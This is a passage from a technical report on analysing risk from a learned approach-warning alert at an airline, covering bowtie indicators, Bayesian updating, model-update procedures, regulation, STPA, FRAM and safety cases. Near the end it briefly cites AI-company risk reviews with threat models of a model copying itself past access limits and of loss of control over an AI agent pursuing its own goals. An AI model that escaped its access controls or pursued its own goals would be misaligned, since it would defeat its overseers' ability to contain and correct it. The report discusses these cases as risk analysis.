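That adjustment gives the whole allowance to one set of conditions. If ten sets of conditions each had a tenth of the operations and the same limit, the aircraft could have ten excursions in a million operations without exceeding any of the limits. The limits for all the conditions have to add up to the overall target.

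The published baseline doesn't meet even this generous limit. Its excursion probability in these conditions is 0.000016, although Denney and Pai assume that it meets the target. Their numbers are only illustrative, but a team with real numbers should run the same check before approving a baseline.

The indicator for the perception failover barrier comes from flight tests. The barrier failed in 8 of 32, so its estimated success rate is 75%. Denney and Pai add one standard deviation to be cautious, which gives 82.5%, and arrive at a limit of two failures in ten operations.

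A sample of ten operations is too small. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would break this limit in 47% of such samples, and one that had fallen to 60% would pass in 17% of them. A team that got false warnings from nearly half of its samples would probably stop investigating the warnings.

The airline has more data, so it can do better by counting the approaches that went outside the limits, or drew a callout, when no alert had sounded. With a miss rate of 10%, it should find about 33 of these a month. A monthly limit of 45 would give an unnecessary warning in about one month in 50. If strong tailwinds became more common and the miss rate rose to 17.5%, as in the earlier example, the count would exceed 45 in about 96% of months. The count would also rise if more approaches were heading for instability, so analysts should investigate a warning before concluding that the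 model is at fault.

### Revising the risk level

Denney and Pai use Bayesian updating to combine test results with service data. They describe the barrier's unknown success rate $p$ with a beta distribution, a curve whose two parameters act as counts of successes and failures. If the tests gave $s$ successes and $f$ failures, and service adds $y$ successes and $x$ failures, the update is

$$\text{Beta}(s,\, f) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(s+y,\; f+x), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{s+y}{s+f+x+y}$$

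In their example, the operators want aircraft to clear the runway faster, so they let the aircraft stray further before perception failover disengages the network. The barrier then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations by the original definition of a failure. Adding these 10 operations to the 24 successes and 8 failures from testing gives 30 successes in 42, which lowers the estimated success rate from 75% to 71%.

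With the words "by the original definition", Denney and Pai insist that the measure should stay the same when the practice changes. If the operators also redefined a failure to match their new practice, the records would no longer show the drift.

The threat's probability needs updating too. Obscured markings were initially estimated to occur in 5% of operations, equivalent to 10 in 200. Denney and Pai reason that the markings must have been obscured on the four occasions when the barrier failed, so the estimate becomes 14 in 210, or 6.7%. With both changes, the probability of an excursion rises from 0.000016 to about 0.000024.

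On the grid, the risk is still "low", because each band covers a wide range of probabilities. The risk ratio, the current probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49, which shows the increase. Denney and Pai also suggest fitting a straight line to successive risk ratios, so that an upward slope can reveal drift.

This example counts the same six operations in two incompatible ways, a mistake that would be easy to repeat. The barrier calculation treats them as successful disengagements, which means the markings must have been obscured in all ten operations. The threat calculation treats them as operations with clear markings, where the barrier wasn't needed. If there were only four demands on the barrier, it failed on all of them and its success rate falls to 67%. If there were ten, the markings are obscured in 9.5% of operations. On this path, the frequency of the threat times the barrier's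 failure rate would be 1.8 times its starting value with four demands or 2.2 times with ten, compared with 1.5 in the published calculation. To avoid this mistake, a team has to record demands separately from operations.

The 95% range for the barrier's success rate is also wide after the update, at about 57% to 84%, and still includes the original 75%. Denney and Pai's prototype software passes only the averages through the bowtie, and they plan to add the ranges later.

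In the last step of the example, the operators also set emergency braking to act later. Its success rate is now about 96%, and the probability of an excursion rises to 0.00024. The risk moves up to "medium" and no longer meets the target.

Denney and Pai give the new risk ratio as about 10 relative to the previous revision, but relative to the approved baseline it is 15. The choice of baseline matters because drift often comes in small steps. If an airline investigated only when risk had risen by 50% since the last review, five successive rises of 40% would trigger no investigation but would leave the risk at more than five times the approved level.

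### Why a run without accidents proves little

At the final risk level, an aircraft has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations in these conditions without an excursion, compared with 98% at the approved level. A clean record over 1,000 operations is therefore likely at either level and does little to distinguish them. Ruling out the higher level with 95% confidence would take about 12,500 operations without an excursion.

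Meanwhile, the benefits of the looser practice are visible every day. Aircraft clear the runway sooner, and each uneventful week makes the old margins seem unnecessary.

The same could happen at the airline. Suppose managers ask crews to avoid unnecessary go-arounds, and crews start to act on 65% of true alerts instead of 80%. If the callout still fails as often after a missed or ignored alert, the yearly number of top events rises from 968 to 1,454. Suppose also that one top event in 20,000 leads to an aircraft running off the end of the runway. The chance of five years without such an accident falls only from 79% to 70%. But the monthly count of top events rises from 81 to 121, which analysts would notice almost immediately.

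This is the strongest reason to put indicators on barriers and top events as well as on accidents. These indicators help only if someone has the authority to act on a bad one even when nobody has been hurt.

Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift from changes in the environment, which they handle by updating the probabilities of threats. With a learned barrier, a change such as more frequent tailwinds can also affect the barrier, so the airline would have to update the numbers for both the threat and the barrier.

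### How much weight old data deserve

Bayesian updating as described so far counts every observation equally, however old, so its estimates adapt slowly when conditions change. In the taxiing example, markings were expected to be obscured in 5% of operations but were obscured in four of the ten new ones. If the 5% were right, the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 1,000. Yet the update raises the estimate only to 6.7%, because the 200 older operations outweigh the ten new ones.

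The airline faces the same choice. In testing, the model missed 20 of 200 demands. Then conditions change, and it misses 15 of the next 50. The calculations below start from a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate as equally likely before any data arrive and has the effect of adding one miss and one detection to the count. If the old data have weight $w$, the estimated miss rate is

$$\frac{1 + 20w + 15}{2 + 200w + 50}$$

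| Treatment of the old data | Estimated miss rate | 95% range | Top events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight ($w = 1$) | 14% | 10% to 19% | 1,074 |
| One fifth ($w = 0.2$) | 22% | 14% to 31% | 1,259 |
| Discarded ($w = 0$) | 31% | 19% to 44% | 1,483 |

The last column assumes that crews and callouts perform as before. The choice of weight changes the answer by about 400 top events a year, and the airline has to make that choice itself because the weight can't be derived from a formula.

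Pooling is right if the change doesn't affect the model. For example, the airline may have repainted its aircraft or moved the flights to a different terminal. The model should then perform as it did in testing, and any difference would be due to chance. Here chance is hard to believe as an explanation. With a true miss rate of 10%, the probability of 15 or more misses in 50 is below 1 in 10,000. Even at 15%, the top of the range from the original test, the probability is about 1 in 200.

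Discarding the old data is right if they describe something that no longer exists, such as the model before retraining or the signal from a sensor that technicians have replaced. Doing so leaves the airline with a wide range. The airline also has to check that the 50 new demands are typical and don't all come from one windy week.

A weight of one fifth treats the 200 old demands as if they were 40. Statisticians call this a power prior. It is reasonable when the old conditions partly resemble the new ones, but the fraction needs a justification. An airline with records from earlier changes could check which weight would have best predicted the results after those changes. Without such records, it should choose the weight before seeing the new results and report the estimated miss rate for several weights. Otherwise someone who wants to keep the alert in service can pick a weight that puts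 the estimate under the limit.

If the airline knows what has changed, it has a better method than any single weight. Suppose the model missed 11 of the 20 old demands with a strong tailwind and 9 of the other 180. Of the 50 new demands, it missed 14 of the 25 with a strong tailwind and 1 of the other 25. Its miss rate in each kind of wind is almost the same as before, but strong tailwinds now make up half of the demands instead of a tenth.

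The old data can then keep their full weight within each group. Pooling the old and new data gives a miss rate of 25 in 45 for strong tailwinds and 10 in 205 for other conditions. If half of demands now involve a strong tailwind, the overall miss rate is 30%, almost the same as the new data alone give, but the range narrows to about 23% to 38%. The airline can do this because it recorded the wind for every demand. If the miss rate had also changed within the groups, the airline would have to look for another cause.

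Bayesian updating of bowties is older than its use with learned components. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte described a version for process plants in *Dynamic risk analysis using bow-tie approach* (2012), a year before their work on converting bowties into Bayesian networks. They update the failure probabilities of barriers with Bayes' theorem as new information arrives. For the causes of the top event, they use physical reliability models to recalculate the probability of failure when quantities such as pressure change.

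The barrier half of that method also applies to the airline's alert. The physical half has no close equivalent, because no known law relates wind speed to a neural network's miss rate the way physical models relate pressure to vessel failure. The airline has to measure that relationship and remeasure it after retraining.

### A procedure for model updates

Denney and Pai connect their indicators to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument follows the bowtie from right to left. The risk of an excursion is acceptable if the threats are as rare as the team assumed and the barriers work as well as the team claimed. Each indicator checks one of these assumptions or claims, so when a measurement crosses its threshold, the team can see which part of the argument is no longer supported.

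Safety cases traditionally change very little after approval. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), describes the traditional view that an argument needing an update once the system is in operation was invalid to begin with. A learned component that engineers retrain every year can't meet that standard, so the airline needs a procedure for updates from the start.

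For conventional software, engineers usually analyse which functions a change could affect and repeat only the tests for those. Since retraining can change any part of a learned component's behaviour, Adelard recommends wider retesting and, where the tests reveal new kinds of error, repeating the hazard analysis. The table shows what this could mean for the airline.

| Change | Estimates that lose their support | What to retest | Effect on the diagram |
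|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold, same model | Misses, false alarms, crew response, callout after a failed alert | Stored scores at the new threshold; crews in a simulator | New numbers only |
| Retrained model | All of these, plus calibration and the error rates of any monitor that watches the model | Every recorded demand, grouped by wind, runway and season; a sample of ordinary approaches; crews in a simulator | New numbers, unless the model fails in a new way |
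| New airspeed sensor | All the model's estimates, and the callout's if the pilots' display uses the sensor | Recordings or simulations made with the new sensor | Check whether two barriers now share a part |
| New runway | The model's estimates there and the frequency of each threat | Simulated and recorded approaches to that runway | Add any new threat |
| Alert connected to the autopilot | Everything about the barrier | The whole chain from sensors to control surfaces | Redraw |

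The callout's estimate is easy to forget after a model update because the pilots and their procedures stay the same. Suppose a retrained model halves the miss rate to 5%, and crews respond to alerts as before. If the callout still failed on 80% of the missed demands, top events would fall from 968 to 844 a year. But the new model may have fixed the easier misses and left the ones that pilots also find hard to notice. If the callout fails on 95% of those, top events would fall only to 874. The update is still worth making, but its benefit is about a quarter smaller than the one calculated with the old callout figure.

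Engineers should run the old and new versions on the same demands and compare the results on each one. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 200 approaches and the new one misses 14. The new version might have fixed 12 of the old misses and added 6 on approaches that the old version handled correctly. Engineers should examine those six most closely, because if they all involve the same runway, the update has made that runway more dangerous. The overall improvement could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time.

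Test data also become less reliable with reuse. If engineers try ten versions on the same 200 demands and release the best, its score will be partly luck. They need a second set of demands that they use only for the final version.

The airline can then run the new version silently alongside the old one, recording its alerts without sounding them. This exposes it to about 333 demands a month at no risk to the flights. Installing it on a tenth of the fleet would give only 33 a month, too few to detect anything except a very bad version. Silent running can't show how crews will respond, though, so the airline still needs to run the simulator trial and watch its indicators closely after release. It should also keep the old version ready to reinstall.

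New numbers are enough as long as the same barriers stand on the same paths and fail for reasons already on the diagram. The team has to redraw the bowtie if any of the following happens:

- The change creates a threat or consequence that isn't on the diagram, such as a planner that makes approaches unstable by itself.
- A barrier disappears, a new one appears, or a different person or system carries out one of its steps.
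- Two barriers start to share a sensor, model or training set.
- A real incident follows a path that the diagram doesn't show.

Denney and Pai exclude changes such as replacing a barrier from their framework for now. Redrawing the bowtie therefore means holding another workshop with the pilots and technicians as well as the engineers.

The level of approval should match the size of the change. The engineer responsible for the model can sign the test results but shouldn't approve the release alone, because the barrier also depends on the crew's response. The head of flight operations, who owns the barrier, can approve an update that changes only the numbers in the bowtie and keeps the risk within the approved level. If the structure of the diagram changes or the risk exceeds that level, the decision should go to whoever accepted the original risk, and to the regulator where the rules require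 its approval. A good procedure also requires a signature for changes that people may not think of as updates, such as a memo asking crews to avoid go-arounds.

### Official practice in late 2026

The UK CAA describes a completed bowtie as a snapshot of the risk as people understand it at the time. It tells organisations to review the diagram after a significant incident or accident, and on a schedule, such as once a year. Reviewers should ask whether there are new threats, whether the ratings of controls are still valid and whether the people accountable for them have changed. They should also remove escalation factors that no longer need attention. A companion CAA page, *Using BowTie outputs to support risk management*, suggests comparing the risk before and after a proposed change.

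These rules are sensible for any bowtie, and none is specific to learned components. A yearly review would be too slow for the airline. If the miss rate rose to 31% just after one review, the airline could have about 500 extra top events before the next. The guidance lists safety indicators among the sources for a review, so the airline could start a review whenever an indicator is breached.

The chair of the UK CAA told ministers in a letter, *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), that the authority intended to publish initial regulatory guidance on AI early in 2027. In the meantime, it is mapping how aviation uses AI and looking for gaps in the existing rules.

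The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further, though only for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. A significant change outside the plan still needs FDA review.

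An airline could use a similar plan. It might allow yearly retraining on new recordings if the miss rate doesn't rise in any wind condition and crews in a simulator respond to the alert at least as often as before. Connecting the alert to the autopilot would be outside the plan. Such a plan works best for updates that need only new numbers, because the authority can judge the tests in advance. The plan wouldn't cover changes in the weather, so the airline would still need its indicators.

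The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation, but they were still proposals in September 2026. It published the first, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology and says they address challenges including transparency and human oversight. Whatever the final rules allow, the airline has good reason not to let the alert keep training itself in service. Adelard thinks it is probably infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in such a system is safe. If only engineers can retrain the model, every new version also has a release date and someone to approve it.

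*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. The agency's list of recent work from September 2026 doesn't include that proposal, but it does include draft technical guidance, on which EASA invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends earlier guidance to more advanced automation and to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

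That list comes from a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. The paper warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and lists change management among the evidence authorities should consider. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but gives no thresholds or test sizes. For the alert, the airline could answer with its limit of 45 missed demands a month, the name of the person who investigates a breach, and the conditions under which that person can switch the alert off.

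## Choosing another method or combining several

Monthly limits and named owners help only with failures that somebody has thought of, and a bowtie mostly records what the people at the workshop already knew. The airline also needs other methods to look for scenarios that nobody has raised, or to persuade a regulator that the alert is safe enough.

### Safety as a control problem

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the best-known alternative for systems with a lot of software. Its inventor, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, thinks older tools such as the bowtie rely on an incomplete idea of why accidents happen. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that analysts use these tools to look for components that fail, while many modern accidents involve components that work exactly as their designers intended.

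Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when an unexpected reaction began producing gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The operators didn't know about the reaction and kept adding heat until the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. Tests had once shown that the catalyst didn't react with the liquid used for warming, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

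A bowtie could show the closed outlet as an escalation factor for the relief devices. But a team looking for broken barriers has little reason to think of it, because closing the outlet was the correct response to a high liquid level.

STPA starts from control loops instead. A controller, which can be a person or software, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a process model, which represents the current state of the process. A thermostat next to an open window has a wrong process model. It registers the room as cold and heats it when it is already too hot, although nothing has broken.

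### Applying STPA to the alert

In the first of STPA's four steps, the analysts list losses and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a dangerous state of the system, so it is closer to a bowtie's top event than to its hazard. The airline would list two hazards: an aircraft continues below the decision height while unstable, and an aircraft comes too close to another. These are the top events of two separate bowties, but one STPA can cover both.

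Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Flight operations managers | Set procedures and training for crews | Flight data and pilots' reports |
| Engineers | Choose the model's version and threshold | Recorded scores and missed demands |
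| Air traffic controller | Clears the descent; assigns the runway and speed | Radar and radio |
| Alert | Sounds or stops sounding | Aircraft data; the runway selected in the flight computer |
| Monitoring pilot | Makes the callout | Instruments |
| Flying pilot | Corrects the approach or goes around | Instruments, the alert, the callout and the radio |

The table already shows that the alert can't take into account instructions the crew get by radio, because it receives no information about them.

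In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* lists the possibilities: the controller doesn't provide the action, provides it in the wrong context, gets the timing wrong, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Applied to the alert, these questions give four unsafe control actions:

- **No alert:** the alert stays silent while the approach is heading for instability.
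- **False alert:** the alert sounds on a good approach while another aircraft is taking off, and the crew go around.
- **Late alert:** the alert sounds when the crew no longer have time to correct the approach before the decision height.
- **Alert ended too soon:** the alert stops while the aircraft is still outside the limits.

The context matters. A false alert is a nuisance on a quiet evening but dangerous when the airspace ahead is busy.

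The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct one might not have its intended effect. Analysts check each part of the loop for causes such as missing feedback, a wrong process model or a conflict between controllers.

| Loss scenario | Is it on the airline's bowtie? |
|---|---|
| **No alert.** The controller moves the aircraft to a parallel runway at the last minute. The crew fly to it by eye without changing the flight computer, so the alert judges the descent against the wrong runway. | No |
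| **False alert.** The model misreads a gust, and the crew go around towards a departing aircraft. | On the separate bowtie for loss of separation |
| **Late alert.** Engineers make the alert wait until the score has been high for five seconds, to reduce false alarms. On an approach that deteriorates quickly, the crew need those five seconds. | No |
| **Alert ended too soon.** The pilot raises the nose, the descent rate drops and the alert stops. The pilot takes the silence to mean that the approach is stable, but the aircraft is still too fast. | No |
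| **Correct alert, no response.** The controller has told the crew to keep their speed up because of traffic behind them, so they put off slowing down. | No |
| **Alert unavailable.** The crew miss the "alert unavailable" message and assume that silence means a good approach. | The message appears as a safeguard, but nothing shows how it could fail |

The airline's scoring rule would count a late or interrupted alert as a failure, so its numbers would include these cases, but the diagram has no entry to explain them. In most of the rows, every component works as designed, so a team asking "how could this barrier break?" would probably not find these cases.

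These scenarios are invented, so they illustrate STPA's questions but don't measure how much it would find. A good bowtie team might think of some of them without STPA, and could add any of them to the diagram as a one-line escalation factor. Unlike a bowtie, STPA doesn't separate prevention from recovery, so it wouldn't show at a glance that the bed beyond the runway is the only barrier that works without the crew. It also wouldn't produce the figure of 968 top events a year, because Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce safety limits rather than by the probability of failures.

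STPA is most useful early. The *STPA Handbook* recommends starting while the design is still a concept and adding detail as the design develops. Making the cockpit display show which runway the alert is using would be much cheaper at the concept stage than after certification.

### When every part varies normally

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary work varies and how those variations combine. It suits a problem found when testing the bowtie's assumptions, in which a late clearance, a late alert and a radio call are each normal but cause trouble together.

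A FRAM model consists of functions, which are the things that people and machines do. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024), a preprint that combines FRAM with bowties, describes each function by six aspects. For the function "warn of an unstable approach", they could be:

| Aspect | Meaning | For the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | Data from an aircraft that has begun its approach |
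| Output | What it produces | An alert |
| Precondition | What must already be true | The flight computer has the right runway |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Working sensors and computing time |
| Control | What regulates it | The approved threshold |
| Time | When it must happen | Early enough for the crew to correct the approach |

The analyst then connects the functions. For example, the alert is an input to "correct the approach". "Answer the radio" and "watch the instruments" both need the monitoring pilot's attention, so a long radio call weakens the monitoring even though neither function has failed.

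Suppose the alert usually sounds 45 seconds before the decision height. The flying pilot takes 10 seconds to decide what to do and 20 to correct the approach, which leaves 15 seconds to spare. These figures and the variations below are invented.

| Variation | Time lost |
|---|---|
| The controller clears the descent late, so the aircraft is higher and takes longer to correct | 8 seconds |
| The alert sounds later than usual | 6 seconds |
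| The monitoring pilot is on the radio, and the flying pilot waits for a second opinion | 5 seconds |

Any two of these variations fit within the 15 seconds, but all three take 19, so the aircraft reaches the decision height four seconds before the pilot has finished correcting it. A pilot that close to a stable approach may well be tempted to continue.

If each variation occurred independently on one demand in ten, all three would coincide about 4 times in the airline's 4,000 demands a year. But a busy controller may both clear the descent late and make more radio calls. If those two variations always occurred together, all three would coincide about 40 times a year. An analyst using FRAM has to look for such connections, which a bowtie has no place to show.

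The preprint proposes redrawing every bowtie barrier as a FRAM function, with one model for the events before the top event and another for those after it. A barrier's output can then change the conditions for the next barrier. As in a Bayesian network, the model would predict 968 top events for the airline instead of 560 only if it passed on how the alert had failed. It can do this because analysts can attach values to each function for later functions to use.

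The preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, acknowledges that FRAM is more complex and harder to communicate than a bowtie. The airline would also need timings from real approaches, because a difference of a few seconds could change the conclusion here. Modelling this one stretch of the approach with FRAM is realistic, but a model of the whole flight could have too many connections to tell which ones matter.

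### Turning a barrier into a claim

A safety case organises the results of other analyses into an argument. It doesn't find scenarios by itself. Many engineers draw the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN). Rectangles contain goals, which are claims that need support. Parallelograms contain strategies for breaking a goal into smaller ones, and circles contain solutions, which are references to evidence. Other shapes record context and assumptions. Arrows lead from the main goal down to the evidence.

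The airline's alert barrier could become this part of a safety case:

| GSN element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main goal | The alert with crew response stops at least 55% of demands |
| Context | The approved model version, threshold and runways |
| Strategy | Argue separately about detection, response and changes in service |
| Goal: detection | The alert sounds in time on at least 85% of demands |
| Solution | A replay of 200 recorded demands, in which the model missed 20 |
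| Goal: response | Crews act on at least 66% of true alerts |
| Solution | A simulator trial in which crews acted on 40 of 50 true alerts |
| Goal: changes in service | The airline will notice if either rate falls |
| Solution | Monthly counts of missed demands and ignored alerts, each with a named owner |
| Assumption | The recorded and simulated approaches resemble those in service |

The best estimate of the barrier's success rate is 72%, but the main goal uses 55% because a claim must allow for the uncertainty in its evidence. The lower ends of the two 95% ranges are 85% and 66%, and their product is 56%.

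This argument covers only one barrier. The airline also has to support a claim about the overall risk, such as keeping top events below its limit of 700 a year. If the team lists "the barriers fail independently" as an assumption, the calculation gives 560 and the argument succeeds. It fails if the calculation accounts for dependence between the barriers, which raises the figure to 968. Both versions would look equally complete, so a reviewer has to question the assumption.

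*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why a safety case can't replace a risk analysis. Safety case developers look for the minimum evidence needed for a credible argument, while risk analysts try to map the ways harm can occur. The developers also often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. For example, the airline's safety case uses responses in a simulator to support a claim about responses in service.

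Looking for defeaters, the conditions under which an argument would fail, helps expose such weaknesses. For the response goal, one defeater would be that the simulator crews knew they were in a trial of the alert. But a list of defeaters follows the structure of the argument, so it may omit a path to harm that isn't in the argument.

Leveson objects that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She cites the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which found that the assurance work had focused on showing the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. Touzet and colleagues report that she has suggested safety cases would work better if their writers tried to show that the system was unsafe. The airline could follow this advice by asking a pilot and an engineer who had no part in the project to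 look for flaws in the finished case.

### What the comparisons found

Very little evidence compares these methods directly. *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes in the Development and Testing* (2019) comes closest to the airline's question. It applied both methods to a small hydroponics installation, which grows plants in water and controls the water's quality automatically. The bowtie produced 22 prevention barriers and 7 recovery barriers. STPA produced 204 causal factors, which led to 94 countermeasures in the software, hardware and user information.

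A causal factor is much smaller than a barrier, so these totals don't show that STPA found seven times as many hazards. Even the 94 countermeasures aren't comparable with the 29 barriers, since one barrier may need several design changes and some countermeasures may be single lines in a manual. More usefully, STPA identified several hazards with no visible connection to any barrier on the bowtie. The bowtie showed which measures prevented the event and which limited the harm.

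*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA with two methods related to the bowtie, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts list how each component can fail and what would follow. STPA covered a wider variety of software safety requirements than the other two, but inexperienced analysts needed more time for it.

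Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues to be the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP, the guideword method that many teams use before drawing a bowtie. An experienced HAZOP team analysed the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, none of which covered the valve behaviour that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. After the fire, an STPA team that knew nothing about it analysed the same design information and identified both the cause and the correction. The STPA team had fewer than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

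That result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, and the STPA came after a fire that HAZOP had failed to anticipate. A plant chosen because HAZOP had prevented an accident there would have favored HAZOP. Leveson also has an interest in the result because she invented STPA, although she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

Some results are less favourable to STPA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared it with FMEA on a vehicle collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* notes that STPA's advantage is still contested, and that it may find different causes of harm from other methods, but not more of them. If so, STPA would be better used alongside a bowtie than as a replacement for one.

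There is even less evidence comparing FRAM with other methods. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) applies all four methods to an automatic emergency brake, but judges them by how well they suit automated vehicles in practice, using a theory of why people adopt technology. *Comparing Modelling Approaches in Aviation Safety* (Bosse) applies FRAM, event trees, an agent-based simulation and STAMP, the theory behind STPA, to a 1995 runway incursion. Hross, Wang and Son, three graduate students, compare the bowtie with the version of STAMP for investigating accidents, using the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191. Explaining a known accident is easier than predicting one, so the last two comparisons can't show which method would have given a warning in time.

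No published study appears to have applied the bowtie, STPA and FRAM to the same learned component and counted what each found. Such counts would be hard to interpret anyway. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is hard to tell whether an analysis has found every cause of a hazard. The paper suggests checking the predicted causes against incidents over the system's lifetime, but researchers usually compare methods with each other.

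The airline could run a small version of that check by giving two teams the same documents and the same number of hours, with one team drawing a bowtie and the other carrying out an STPA. It would hold back 30 incident reports about cockpit alerts, then count how many incidents each team had anticipated. Both teams would need training in their method, since Leveson complains that many published comparisons used HAZOP experts but STPA beginners.

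### Applications to learned components

Analysts can apply STPA to a learned component without explaining its internal workings. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes applying STPA to the system around an advanced AI model, where hazards can arise from interactions with users and other software. It argues that the resulting loss scenarios would improve a risk assessment even when the developer doesn't write a full safety case.

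It cites a pilot at Google as evidence that a modest effort can be worthwhile. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate relies on hindsight and concerns the reliability of an online service, so it is weak evidence of how well STPA works on a learned component.

Touzet and colleagues apply the method to the release of a large language model. One controller in their example is an automated policy check that decides which requests the model may answer. The unsafe control action is approving a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure while the human override is delayed. As with the airline's alert, the danger arises when software judges wrongly and a person responds too late.

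*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces another method, DeepSTPA, which extends STPA with control actions from the development process and from the detailed functions of the learned model. For the alert, these would include the engineers' decisions about which flights to label as stable. The paper reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but that DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. Examining more control actions will naturally produce a longer list of hazards, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra hazards matter.

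The SafeTeam Consortium's workshop rejected the bowtie for higher levels of automation. The consortium suggests STPA for automated flight decks and FRAM for machine-learning tools that help with decisions during landing. The airline's alert fits both descriptions, but the consortium had not yet tested either suggestion.

### Bowties for general-purpose AI

Reviews of risk methods for general-purpose AI rate the bowtie more favourably than SafeTeam does. *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, by Koessler and Schuett, concerns companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It rates the bowtie "recommended" and STPA "encouraged", the second and third of its three ratings, after "strongly recommended". It recommends the bowtie because the method is quick, easy to explain to managers and auditors, and focused on controls, which many other techniques ignore.

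The bowtie's simplicity is also its main weakness. It leaves out interactions, so the review describes it as unsuitable for problems such as competition between AI companies. If one company shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, a rival may do the same, which puts more pressure on the first.

One of the review's own examples shows how easily a bowtie can oversimplify. The top event is a model copying itself during or after training. The prevention barriers include limits on what the model and the people who work with it can access, and access limits appear again among the recovery barriers. If the model copied itself by getting around those limits, they may offer little protection afterwards, but they would count twice in the diagram.

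The review also warns that a detailed bowtie of an AI company's safeguards would help an attacker, so the company has to protect the diagram. This concern applies less to airlines.

Touzet and colleagues also include the bowtie among the techniques that could help with advanced AI, because it shows the whole path from causes to harm and the safety barriers along it. In their example, the central event is loss of control over a powerful AI agent. One of the prevention barriers is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Under the tests in the CCPS and Energy Institute handbook, red teaming would count only as a safeguard, because finding a problem doesn't stop it. The example also lists "AI pursues its own goals" as a consequence, although this describes no harm.

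They also warn against adding up the failure probabilities of separate parts, because this ignores dependence between them, as the airline's figure of 560 top events did. They recommend first building detailed scenarios, which a bowtie can help with, and then estimating their likelihood with methods that allow for dependence, such as Bayesian networks.

### The regulator's test

An airline can approach the UK regulator, the CAA, without settling this debate first. According to the SafeTeam Consortium, regulators typically don't prescribe a method for assessing machine-learning systems under development. They judge whether the chosen method deals with the critical safety problems, and whether the applicant understands the system, its risks and the measures against them. The CAA also has guidance on how it assesses safety cases for changes to an operation. SafeTeam expects this guidance to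 be useful for its own predictor of unstable approaches once the predictor is ready.

The remaining risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under the CAA's definition, an organisation meets this test when it has taken all reasonable action and the time, effort and money needed to do more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the further reduction in risk. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison.

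Suppose extra simulator training led crews to act on 95% of true alerts instead of 80%. If the callout still failed on 90% of the alerts they ignored, top events would fall from 968 to 482 a year. At the earlier invented rate of one runway overrun per 20,000 top events, the training would prevent about one overrun every 41 years. If an overrun costs £40 million on average, including the harm to people, the benefit is about £1 million a year.

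If the training cost £2 million a year, twice its benefit, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, that cost is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the airline should expect to pay for the training, which would also bring top events below the airline's limit of 700. If the training cost £50 million a year, the airline would have a strong case for refusing. The CAA's definition doesn't set the point between those figures at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

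The choice of analysis can affect the answer. If the airline assumed that its barriers failed independently, it would expect the training to reduce top events from 560 to 290, and would value the benefit at only £540,000 a year. The training would then appear to cost nearly four times its benefit, and the risk would already seem within the limit.

### Choosing by purpose

The most useful method depends on what the airline is trying to do.

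| Purpose | Method | Use for the alert | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
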